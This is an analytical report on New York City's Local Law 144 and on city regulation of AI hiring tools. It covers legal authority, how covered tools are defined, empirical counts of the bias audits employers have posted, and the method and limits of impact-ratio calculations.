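# City Regulation of AI in Hiring and Public Services: What It Has Achieved and What It Shows About Subnational Governance

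## What cities can regulate and how New York's hiring law works

Cities regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through local laws, purchasing rules and internal policies. Much of this regulation concerns software that helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or whom the police stop. In the United States, cities have acted partly because Congress has passed no broad AI law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and municipalities as finding their own way without national legislation.

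A city regulates AI both as a lawmaker, setting conditions for private firms, chiefly employers, and as a user of AI, setting conditions for its own departments. New York City has rules of both kinds. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The GUARD Act, a package of bills that the council passed on November 25, 2025, covers the city's own systems. According to the New York City Council (2025), the package creates an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate public complaints, and it sets citywide standards for fairness testing and privacy. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted the package as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city government's use of algorithms.

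A city needs different tools to regulate private firms than to regulate its own departments. To control a firm, it needs legal authority over the firm, a way to find out what the firm does, and a way to penalize it. It can order its own departments to stop using a system, but then the city government is regulating itself.

### Where city power comes from

The US Constitution does not mention cities, which get their powers from the states. Under an older doctrine called Dillon's Rule, courts read those powers narrowly and resolved doubts in the state's favor. Many states have since adopted home rule, a general grant of power that lets a city pass local laws without asking the legislature each time.

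The *New York Constitution* contains such a grant in Article IX. Local governments may pass laws on their own "property, affairs or government" and on ten listed subjects. These include the hours, protection and welfare of the city's own employees, and the wages and protection of people who work for its contractors. The broadest subject is the safety, health and well-being of persons within the city, which is the natural basis for a rule on private employers. No local law under these powers may be inconsistent with the constitution or with a general state law, meaning one that applies to all cities alike.

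Cities use this authority mainly through consumer and employment law, purchasing, and control of their own staff. New York placed Local Law 144 in the part of its code that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of AI in public space, treats procurement as a point of democratic control because cities buy many of their AI systems. It also lists cities' control over their administrative data and their ability to set up channels for complaint and remedy. As for staff, QNS (2025) reported that the New York council voted on December 18, 2025 for a task force to examine how AI is entering city agencies.

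### Where city power stops

The most obvious limit on a city's power to regulate is its territory. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' behavior under Local Law 144, points out that New York can bind employers in its jurisdiction but not software developers based elsewhere. Most employers lease their hiring tools from such developers. The law therefore places its duties on the employer, who often cannot see the code or the training data. It covers employment agencies located in the city and jobs tied to an office there, including remote jobs.

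A lack of money and expertise also limits cities. In *New York*, a summary of the state's home rule law, Diller (2017) notes that the state tightly controls local taxing, borrowing and spending. Few local governments have developed much capacity for AI. Jordan (2026), in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, reports that 96 percent of mayors are interested in using AI, while 10 percent have assigned staff to it and 9 percent of local governments have formal policies for their internal use. Most also depend on vendors. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that five of the seven US cities whose employees were interviewed could not develop AI systems themselves. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) found no city in its sample that developed complex systems entirely in-house. This dependence weakens purchasing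 as a way to regulate AI, because a city can write demands into a contract but often has no in-house alternative if the vendor refuses them.

The last limit is preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Giffords, a gun-safety organization that tracks local powers, cites a 2001 decision of New York's highest court on the two ways this happens. A local law is invalid if it directly conflicts with a state statute or if it regulates a field that the state has taken over.

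Diller notes that in 2006 the same court struck down a New York City law requiring city contractors to provide benefits to their employees' domestic partners, so even a city's power over its own contracts has limits. Diller also cites the state's 2017 decision to override the city's five-cent fee on plastic bags. Under the state constitution, a state law aimed at particular cities normally needs a request from the city concerned, but courts have found a statewide interest in most such laws, which removes the need for a request. Diller concludes that essentially all local enactments in New York are open to preemption. This includes AI rules, although the US Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation from a bill on July 1, 2025, as Hung recounts in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). European cities work under national law and, within the European Union, under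 the EU's AI Act.

### Accountability as a chain of five links

A firm can obey an AI rule to the letter without anyone having to answer for a bad system. Accountability, in the sense that matters for judging these rules, is a chain of five links:

1. Covered: a rule applies to the system, and outsiders can tell that it does.
2. Examined: someone with enough independence and access tests the system.
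3. Disclosed: the public, or the people whom the system judges, learn of its use and of the test results.
4. Open to challenge: those people, or someone acting for them, can contest the system or its decisions.
5. Changed or penalized: when the system fails, its owner must repair or withdraw it, or pay.

When an early link in the chain fails, the later ones usually fail too. If an employer decides that its software falls outside a law, there is no audit to publish and little for a rejected applicant to contest. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, emphasize the second link, arguing that AI rules are impossible to enforce without the ability to test systems for compliance. They also distinguish external auditors, who are independent but work for the organization being audited, from third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, who do not work for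 it. Local Law 144 relies on external auditors.

The chain tests whether anyone is accountable for a system, not whether the system is fair. A tool that no one examines may treat everyone well, but nobody outside the firm would know.

### Local Law 144 in outline

Local Law 144 applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), roughly defined as software that scores, ranks or classifies people and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers and employment agencies that use these tools have three duties.

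- Yearly audit. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the year before its use, comparing outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor may not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it.
- Public summary. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website, with the date on which it began to use the tool.
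- Notice. At least ten business days before use, the employer must tell candidates and employees who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but DCWP's rule states that employers need not provide an alternative process. Other laws, such as those on disability, may still require an accommodation.

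Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark for the audit. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, described the bill as a ban on tools unless an audit could show that they would not discriminate, but the text requires only that the audit take place and that the summary be public. Employers can be penalized for a missing audit, summary or notice, but not for a poor result. The City of New York confirmed in its June 2023 guidance that the law does not require employers to take any specific action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination continue to apply.

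Those penalties are modest. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the law is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate or employee. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. This figure is approximate because the first day carries the lower cap, missed notices could add to the total, and *Null Compliance* found the text unclear on whether violations count per system, per applicant or per job posting. In 2022 DCWP proposed standard fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that.

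DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice. The department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. City lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. The law gives job candidates no new right to sue but preserves any rights they have under other laws.

The council passed the bill on November 10, 2021, by 38 votes to 4. Mayor Bill de Blasio supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Targets Artificial Intelligence Bias in Hiring Under New Law* (2021), but let it become law in December without his signature. It took effect on January 1, 2023, while DCWP was still writing the rules employers needed to comply. The department had published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, which added the bar on auditors with a financial interest. Enforcement was first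 postponed to April 15, 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* overview. DCWP issued the final rules that April, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

### Why the council acted and what supporters expected

New York's council took up the city's own algorithms before it turned to hiring software. The New York City ADS Task Force (2019) studied the automated decision systems that city agencies use and delivered its recommendations in November 2019. *Null Compliance* calls the city's early transparency efforts "troubled" and dates the turn toward commercial systems to early 2020, when Council Member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the hiring bill.

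Employers were by then using software to screen résumés and to evaluate candidates' faces and voices in video interviews. Cumbo told SHRM, the human resources association, that the aim was equality in all forms of hiring. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who backed the bill, warned in the same article that unchecked tools would reproduce and amplify past discrimination. In a well-known case, Amazon had abandoned a résumé scanner after finding that it favored men for technical jobs. Brookings notes that ten US senators wrote to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in December 2020 to urge an investigation of AI hiring tools.

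The first draft would have required vendors to provide a bias audit before selling a tool. Eleven civil rights, labor and civic groups opposed it in a letter published by BetaNYC (2020), one of the signatories. They shared Cumbo's aim but argued that an audit before sale could not show how a tool affected a particular employer's applicants, and that firms might get by with a perfunctory internal check. The council met part of this objection by making employers responsible for the audit and requiring independent auditors. It did not adopt the groups' proposals for liability when a tool proves biased or for a right to sue. The groups had feared that without these the law would be "little more than a dead letter".

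Supporters expected the law to work mainly through disclosure. O'Brien reported that they compared the bill to New York's rule that chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus. According to *Null Compliance*, the reasoning was that candidates who could read the audits would make informed choices, and that employers and vendors would have an incentive to use fairer tools. Stoyanovich, in NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology*, expected informed consent and "at least a limited form of recourse", and thought audits would help employers check vendors' sales claims. Businesses put up little resistance. Pymetrics, a vendor that already published fairness audits and so stood to gain, lobbied for the bill, and the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce thought employers were unlikely to find it a burden.

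Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, supported auditing but thought the city's standard was so weak that it could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. She also objected that the audits left out age and disability. The calorie comparison is also weak because a diner who dislikes a number can order another dish, whereas a candidate who dislikes an audit result may have to stop pursuing the job. Even if an employer offers human review, it doesn't have to publish figures on how biased its reviewers are.

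### Main kinds of city AI rule

The main kinds of rule in the United States and Europe, each with a prominent example, are:

- 2019, bans on a particular use: San Francisco prohibited its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.
- 2020, public registers: Amsterdam and Helsinki began to publish lists of algorithms that their governments use.
- 2021, principles for a city's own AI: Barcelona adopted a municipal strategy, which The GovLab includes in its survey of local AI governance.
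- 2021, duties on private employers: New York City passed Local Law 144.
- 2022, reporting by city agencies: New York City began to require reports on agencies' algorithmic tools, under the law in AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A* entry.
- 2025, assessment before use: the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act.

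## Which hiring tools are covered and what employers disclose

Local Law 144 applies to only some hiring software, and each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. Few employers have published audits, but the low number is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

### The legal definition

The statute, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes, defines an AEDT by four features:

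- Technique: the tool is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
- Output: it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- Use: the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".
- Decision: the decision concerns employment and affects a person.

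Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a technique is covered if it generates a prediction or classification and if a computer at least partly determined the inputs and their relative importance in order to improve accuracy. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes a scoring formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. Software that tags résumés by keyword or ranks cover letters produces the kind of output the rule covers, while software that only transcribes an interview does not.

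The rule covers early stages of hiring. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer that uses a tool only to screen résumés and schedule interviews still needs an audit. But a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position, so software that searches for recruits who have not applied appears to fall outside the rule.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "substantially assist or replace", which could describe almost any score that a recruiter looks at. DCWP limited it to three cases:

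1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers no other factor.
2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The law does not apply to a recruiter who considers a score but gives equal weight to something else, as long as the recruiter does not use the score to overrule another conclusion. *Null Compliance* found no vendor whose tools fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so in practice, which tools the law covers depends on what "substantially assist" means.

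### How lobbying and public comments shaped the wording

DCWP's first draft, published in September 2022, already contained the three cases. The third was broader than it is now, because it covered output that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, according to National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. Even so, the law firm Littler, in *New York City Proposes Regulations*, read the draft as limiting the law's scope.

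The second draft, in December 2022, dropped the word "modify", as the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted in *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant "strong", then lowers the rating to "good" after seeing a low software score, but still grants the interview. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it, so only the first draft would have covered this use. Morgan Lewis' *NYC Postpones Enforcement of AI Bias Law Until April 2023* (2023) called the change a slight narrowing. DCWP said it had modified the definition "to ensure greater focus".

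Many of those who testified or wrote to DCWP in the next round of comments, in January 2023, addressed the definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. Groves and colleagues analyzed the 46 comments from that round. The commenters included 13 civil society organizations, seven system developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Vendors and platforms generally called the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry commenters asked DCWP to keep it. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed rule defined the tools too narrowly.

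DCWP kept the criterion and the three cases in the final rule of April 2023, but it widened the definition by dropping a condition. The first draft covered a tool only if a computer also refined its inputs using cross-validation (checking a model against data held back from its training) or training and testing data, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York City Issues Proposed Regulations*. Under the final rule, an employer cannot avoid the law by showing that its vendor skipped this refinement.

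Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They base this on the comments, in which vendors sought narrower definitions and exceptions, and on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, most of them involved in auditing. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it.

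This evidence shows what companies wanted and that they got much of it, but it is weaker evidence that their lobbying was the cause. The three cases were already in DCWP's first draft, months before the January comments that Groves and colleagues analyzed, and the deletion of "modify" also preceded those comments. Lobbying may have influenced the earlier stages, but the January comments cannot show that. Some of the paper's authors had also submitted comments, so they were participants in the dispute.

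### One résumé ranker and three employers

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it, so the same software can be covered at one firm and not at another. Suppose three New York employers lease the same résumé-ranking software. Each combines the software's score with a recruiter's rating and a score for experience, all out of 100, and interviews everyone whose weighted total is at least 60. One applicant gets 20 from the software, 70 from the recruiter and 70 for experience.

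| Employer | Software's weight | Recruiter's weight | Experience's weight | Applicant's total | Does Local Law 144 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50 | Yes |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 55 | No |
| C | One third | One third | One third | 53 | No |

All three employers reject the applicant because of the software score. A software score of 70 would have brought the total to 70 in each case. Only Employer A gives the software more weight than anything else, so only A needs an audit. At B and C, the software has no separate conclusion to overrule, because the recruiter's rating is just one number in the sum. If Employer A switched to equal weights, it would fall outside the law and still reject this applicant.

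A recruiter with 300 résumés may start at the top of a ranked list and stop after 40. The recruiter assigned no weights, but the ranking determined which 260 résumés went unread. DCWP's rule does not explain how to measure weight in such a case. In January 2026, DLA Piper's *Critical Audit of NYC AI Hiring Law Signals Increased Risk for Employers* (2026) still described coverage as "a highly fact-specific analysis" and encouraged employers to examine with their lawyers how they weigh each tool's output.

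Outsiders cannot do that analysis. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year and said it needed data analytics to process them. The comment does not describe how recruiters used the results, so a reader cannot tell whether the law applied.

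### What employers must post, and where

DCWP's final rule requires an employer to post the audit summary and the date of the audit "in a clear and conspicuous manner" on the employment section of its website. The employer can instead post a clearly labeled link to another site with this information. It must keep the information up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

Employers have more choice about the notice to applicants, which they may post on the employment section of their website, include in the job posting, or send by mail or email. A web search will miss notices sent only by mail or email. Employers do not have to file either document with the city, and DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so anyone counting them has to search company websites one at a time.

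### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* reports on such a search, conducted in the fall of 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers they had identified in a pilot search for audits. After removing businesses far from New York, they drew a random sample of 391.

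The investigators were 155 Cornell students, who took part for extra credit after an hour of training. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, roughly the time a dedicated job seeker might spend, but did not submit applications. The researchers then checked everything the students had flagged and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed, which turned up two more audit reports.

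| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The researchers found no audits from employment agencies, although the law covers them too.

These percentages do not describe New York employers in general. Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs, and employers in retail or food service may use different tools. The sampling list also included employers whose audits the pilot search had already found, which probably raised the audit rate. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

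The students often could not find the audits that the law's supporters expected job seekers to read and act on. They clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in page footers, career FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files. Many were among privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, and the students struggled to tell them apart. The researchers had told the students to flag anything that could plausibly be an audit report, and 31 percent of the records they flagged were audit reports.

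Some documents were confusing even to a careful reader. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. In other statements that students took for notices, companies said they did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone. Considering other factors does not exempt an employer, because the tool may still carry more weight than any of them. Those who found an audit got little help from it, since none explained its figures well enough to guide a decision about whether to apply.

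### Null compliance

Of the 391 employers, 373 (about 95 percent) showed no audit, but *Null Compliance* rejects the conclusion that they were all breaking the law. The paper's title is its term for a situation in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, because the outsider does not know whether the law applies. The employer itself may or may not be complying.

The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. Under DCWP's rule, they differ in their legal consequences:

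- No breach: the employer uses no AEDT. A missing online notice is also lawful if the employer sends its notices by mail or email.
- Breach: the employer uses an AEDT but has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor while using the tool, or has an audit and has decided not to post it.
- Depends on the facts: the employer has decided that its tool is outside the law, which may be right or wrong, or has posted the documents where people struggle to find them, which may not be "clear and conspicuous".

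Researchers can therefore count employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they do not know how many employers the law covers. The number of published audits is also an imperfect guide to coverage, since the employer with the disclaimer, for instance, may have published an audit that the law did not require.

Job seekers are in the same position. The law gives them no formal way to contest an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. They can complain to DCWP about a missing audit, but they would have to suspect that the employer uses a tool and guess how much weight the employer gives it. Accountability can therefore fail before anyone has examined the tool.

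### Later counts and missing renewals

The number of audits people find depends heavily on how they search. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, written for the Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black found public results from five companies by mid-September 2023. A month earlier, the pilot search for *Null Compliance* had found 19 reports, 14 from employers and five from vendors, although the law does not require vendors to publish anything.

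*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much longer search, in which a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the project. They searched employers' career pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and compared lists with other researchers. When they found an audit on an auditor's website, they looked for others by the same firm.

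They found 44 audit reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or several kinds of job. Fewer than 31 of the organizations were employers, since some were vendors posting audits of their own products. None of the audits dealt only with promotion, although the law covers both hiring and promotion.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent (roughly ten) of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software. A company can use such software without being covered by the law. The software may only store applications and schedule interviews, and even a program that ranks applicants is covered only if the employer gives the ranking enough weight. The difference between the two percentages therefore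 does not show how many companies are evading the law.

Although audits are required every year, the team could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. In the other 12 cases, the employer may have let the audit lapse or stopped using the tool, or the team may have missed the new report. Some new reports may not have been due yet, because the search ended before the year did. DCWP's rule requires employers to post the date they began using a tool, which would help in judging when their duties started, but the team could not identify that date for 86 percent of the audits.

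Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results. The six-month posting rule does not prevent this because it does not expressly require employers to keep superseded audits online. The team saved permanent copies and published a list of them, but lost one report because its owner took it down before the team had properly preserved it. Without the team's copies, nobody could compare a tool's results from one year to the next.

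### Few covered employers or widespread avoidance

The numbers may be low because the law covers few employers, or because many covered employers do not comply. Employers can also legally avoid coverage by changing how they use a tool.

The wording of the rule supports the first reading. An employer can stay outside the law by giving one other factor as much weight as the software and not letting the software overrule other conclusions. Employers' answers also support this reading. Of the 26 that completed the follow-up survey for *Null Compliance*, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. But the researchers had sent 387 emails, so only about 7 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to respond. The answers also do not distinguish employers that had no tool from those that had one and judged it exempt.

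The evidence for noncompliance comes mainly from auditors. According to *Null Compliance*, several told the researchers for *Auditing Work* that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. At least one employer removed an audit it had already published, which showed results for two demographic groups below a common warning level for discrimination. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

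Employers also have a reason to withhold their audits. A published audit can give rejected applicants or federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may therefore advise clients that withholding an audit is less risky than publishing it.

The auditors' accounts are good evidence that some employers break the law, since auditors know which clients paid for audits. The accounts can't show how many employers do so, because they leave out those that never hired an auditor. The narrow definition probably explains a large share of the missing audits, because it excludes many ordinary uses of a score. This is an inference from the wording, and no one has measured how much weight employers give their tools.

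Four kinds of data would help separate the explanations:

- Vendors' customer lists, with the features each customer has switched on, would show which New York employers use software that scores or ranks applicants.
- Hiring records would show how much the scores matter. If recruiters almost never advance anyone below a certain score, the employer may be relying on the software alone, whatever its written policy says.
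- Auditors' client lists, set against the published reports, would reveal audits that employers paid for and withheld.
- Dated records of how each employer weighted its tool would show whether it was always exempt or changed its process after the law passed.

Researchers cannot demand such records from private companies. DCWP could seek some of them in an investigation, but its enforcement has relied on complaints.

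Lawmakers could also make the question easier to answer. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Under that definition, all three employers with the résumé ranker would need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. A broader definition would, however, require employers to audit tools that barely affect their decisions. It would also remove one incentive to rely less on software, since doing so would no longer free employers from the audit.

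## How the bias audit is calculated and what it can show

New York City's Local Law 144 requires one test in a bias audit, an assessment of the tool's disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The statute allows a broader evaluation, but DCWP's rule requires only a short set of calculations. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only the required groups.

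The arithmetic is simple, but the results depend heavily on which applicants the auditor counts, where the data come from and how selective the employer is.

### Rates and ratios

What the tool produces determines which rate the auditor calculates. If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires a selection rate for each group:

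*Selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied*

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate:

*Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group with a score*

The median is the middle score of the whole sample, so about half of all applicants score above it. In both cases the auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

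*Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate*

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50 percent and 40 percent. The men's impact ratio is 50 ÷ 50, or 1.0, and the women's is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8.

The auditor makes this comparison three times: between the sexes, among seven racial and ethnic categories taken from a federal reporting form, and among the 14 combinations of the two. A full audit of one tool therefore contains 23 ratios. At least three are always 1.0, because in each comparison the auditor divides the highest rate by itself.

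The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader categories. DCWP's rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because 25 percent of them score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men.

### The four-fifths rule and what a ratio means

Most readers judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, the threshold. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

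Gerchick and colleagues stress that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a low ratio may still have a defense, such as that the tool measures something the job requires. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be sued. Local Law 144 never mentions the rule, but *Null Compliance* points out that it makes auditors publish the same figures that a disparate-impact investigation would use.

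A ratio measures a difference in outcomes without explaining it. A low ratio may come from a flaw in the software, from differences in the applicants' experience, or from both. A high ratio does not show whether the tool is good at finding capable workers. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample, even though it ignored their qualifications.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

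Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the rates and reports only their number. If another 50 people of unknown sex had applied in the example above, the published ratio for women would still be 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such a ratio could be from the true one. Take a group in which *n* people applied and *s* advanced, and suppose that all *x* unknown applicants belong to it. If none of the unknown applicants advanced, the group's rate is at its lowest, and if all of them advanced, it is at its highest:

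*s ÷ (n + x) ≤ the group's rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)*

For the women, *s* is 40, *n* is 100 and *x* is 50. Their rate lies between 40/150 (about 27 percent) and 90/150 (60 percent). Dividing by the men's rate of 50 percent gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. The women's true ratio could therefore be much lower than the published figure, or high enough that they do better than men.

These bounds rest on the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant is a woman and the men's rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely and present the bounds as a demonstration. The actual ratio could also fall outside them. If 25 of the unknown applicants were women who all advanced and 25 were men who all failed to advance, the women's rate would be 52 percent and the men's 40 percent, for a ratio of 1.3.

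The paper's milder alternative assumes that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, so half of the 50 would be women. The women's rate would then lie between 40/125 and 65/125, and if the men's rate is again 50 percent, the ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04. The researchers preferred the wider bounds because earlier research on hiring suggested that people who withhold their demographic details are unlikely to have the same makeup as those who give them.

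Of the 116 audits in the study, 83 percent reported missing data on sex or race for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants were missing this data than had it. Where audits disclosed the number missing, 70 percent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the wider bounds and 28 percent under the milder assumption. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually fall below 0.8.

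In its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection bars auditors from using software to infer an applicant's missing race or sex. Inference would introduce its own errors, but without it the uncertainty remains. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors publish bounds like these, along with the selection rate of the unknown applicants. Employers already know who advanced, so reporting that rate would require no new questions to applicants, and it could narrow the range.

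### Why the median test can miss bias

The scoring rate has a different weakness. It compares groups at the median, while employers often choose from the very top of the list.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 1.0. But 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men, and the employer interviews only those 20. That means 18 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.11. If the auditor treats the software as a scoring tool, the rule requires the audit to calculate only the first ratio.

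Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) first made this criticism in *Local Law 144*, before enforcement began. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that audits such tools. DCWP's first draft would have compared the groups' average scores, and its second draft used the median instead. Filippi and colleagues considered the median an improvement because comparing averages almost never flagged a problem, even in clearly biased data. But they noted that using the median amounts to assuming that the employer accepts half of all applicants.

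One of their simulated examples has two groups with the same average and median score, 50, but standard deviations of 6 and 14. The average and median tests both show no difference between the groups, yet a cutoff of 64 would admit about 1 percent of the more tightly clustered group and 16 percent of the other. A low cutoff would favor the clustered group, so the same scores can disadvantage either group depending on where the employer sets the cutoff.

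The researchers also tested real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had built ten models that scored people from 0 to 100 and used a cutoff of 50. They compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which gave 20 cases. In three of these, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. In one model, for example, multiracial candidates had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. In a fourth case, a ratio was below 0.8 at the median but not at the cutoff.

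The two measures therefore agreed in 16 of the 20 cases, and one of the three misses was very narrow (0.80 against 0.79). But a cutoff in the middle of the scale is an easy check of the median test. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten sets its cutoff much further from the median, where the two groups' scores can diverge more.

Filippi and colleagues suggest two measures that use the whole range of scores. Both are based on *R(p)*, a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of all applicants. The median test gives only *R(0.5)*. The first measure is the average of *R(p)* over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The second is the share of those values at which *R(p)* is at least 0.8.

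Neither measure fully solves the problem. For multiracial candidates, the average ratio was 0.83, which is above 0.8, so it would also have missed the problem. The share of possible cutoffs with a ratio of at least 0.8 was 65 percent, so about a third would have produced a lower ratio. The researchers recommend calculating the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff when it is known, and reporting several measures together when it is not.

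### Whose data the audit uses

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. An employer may use an audit based on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require the employers in the pool to have hired for the same type of job.

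Pooling data from several employers gives the auditor more people in each group and lets a new customer obtain an audit before it has any records. It can also hide a disparity at a single employer. Suppose one firm in a pool had 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 men and 25 women advanced, a ratio of 0.5. The other firms together had 900 male and 900 female applicants, and 450 men and 450 women advanced. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women advanced, so the first firm can post a ratio of 0.95.

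Employers set different cutoffs for the same software, so this kind of variation is likely. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. A pooled audit is better evidence of a product's average effect than of its effect at the employer that posts the audit.

Pooling probably also explains why different employers posted identical results. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" because the reports did not mention the overlap. They concluded that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates. *Null Compliance* likewise found that its 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports. DCWP lets several employers rely on one audit if each has supplied its data,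 so a duplicate is not a breach in itself. But readers may mistake several reports of the same good result for separate findings.

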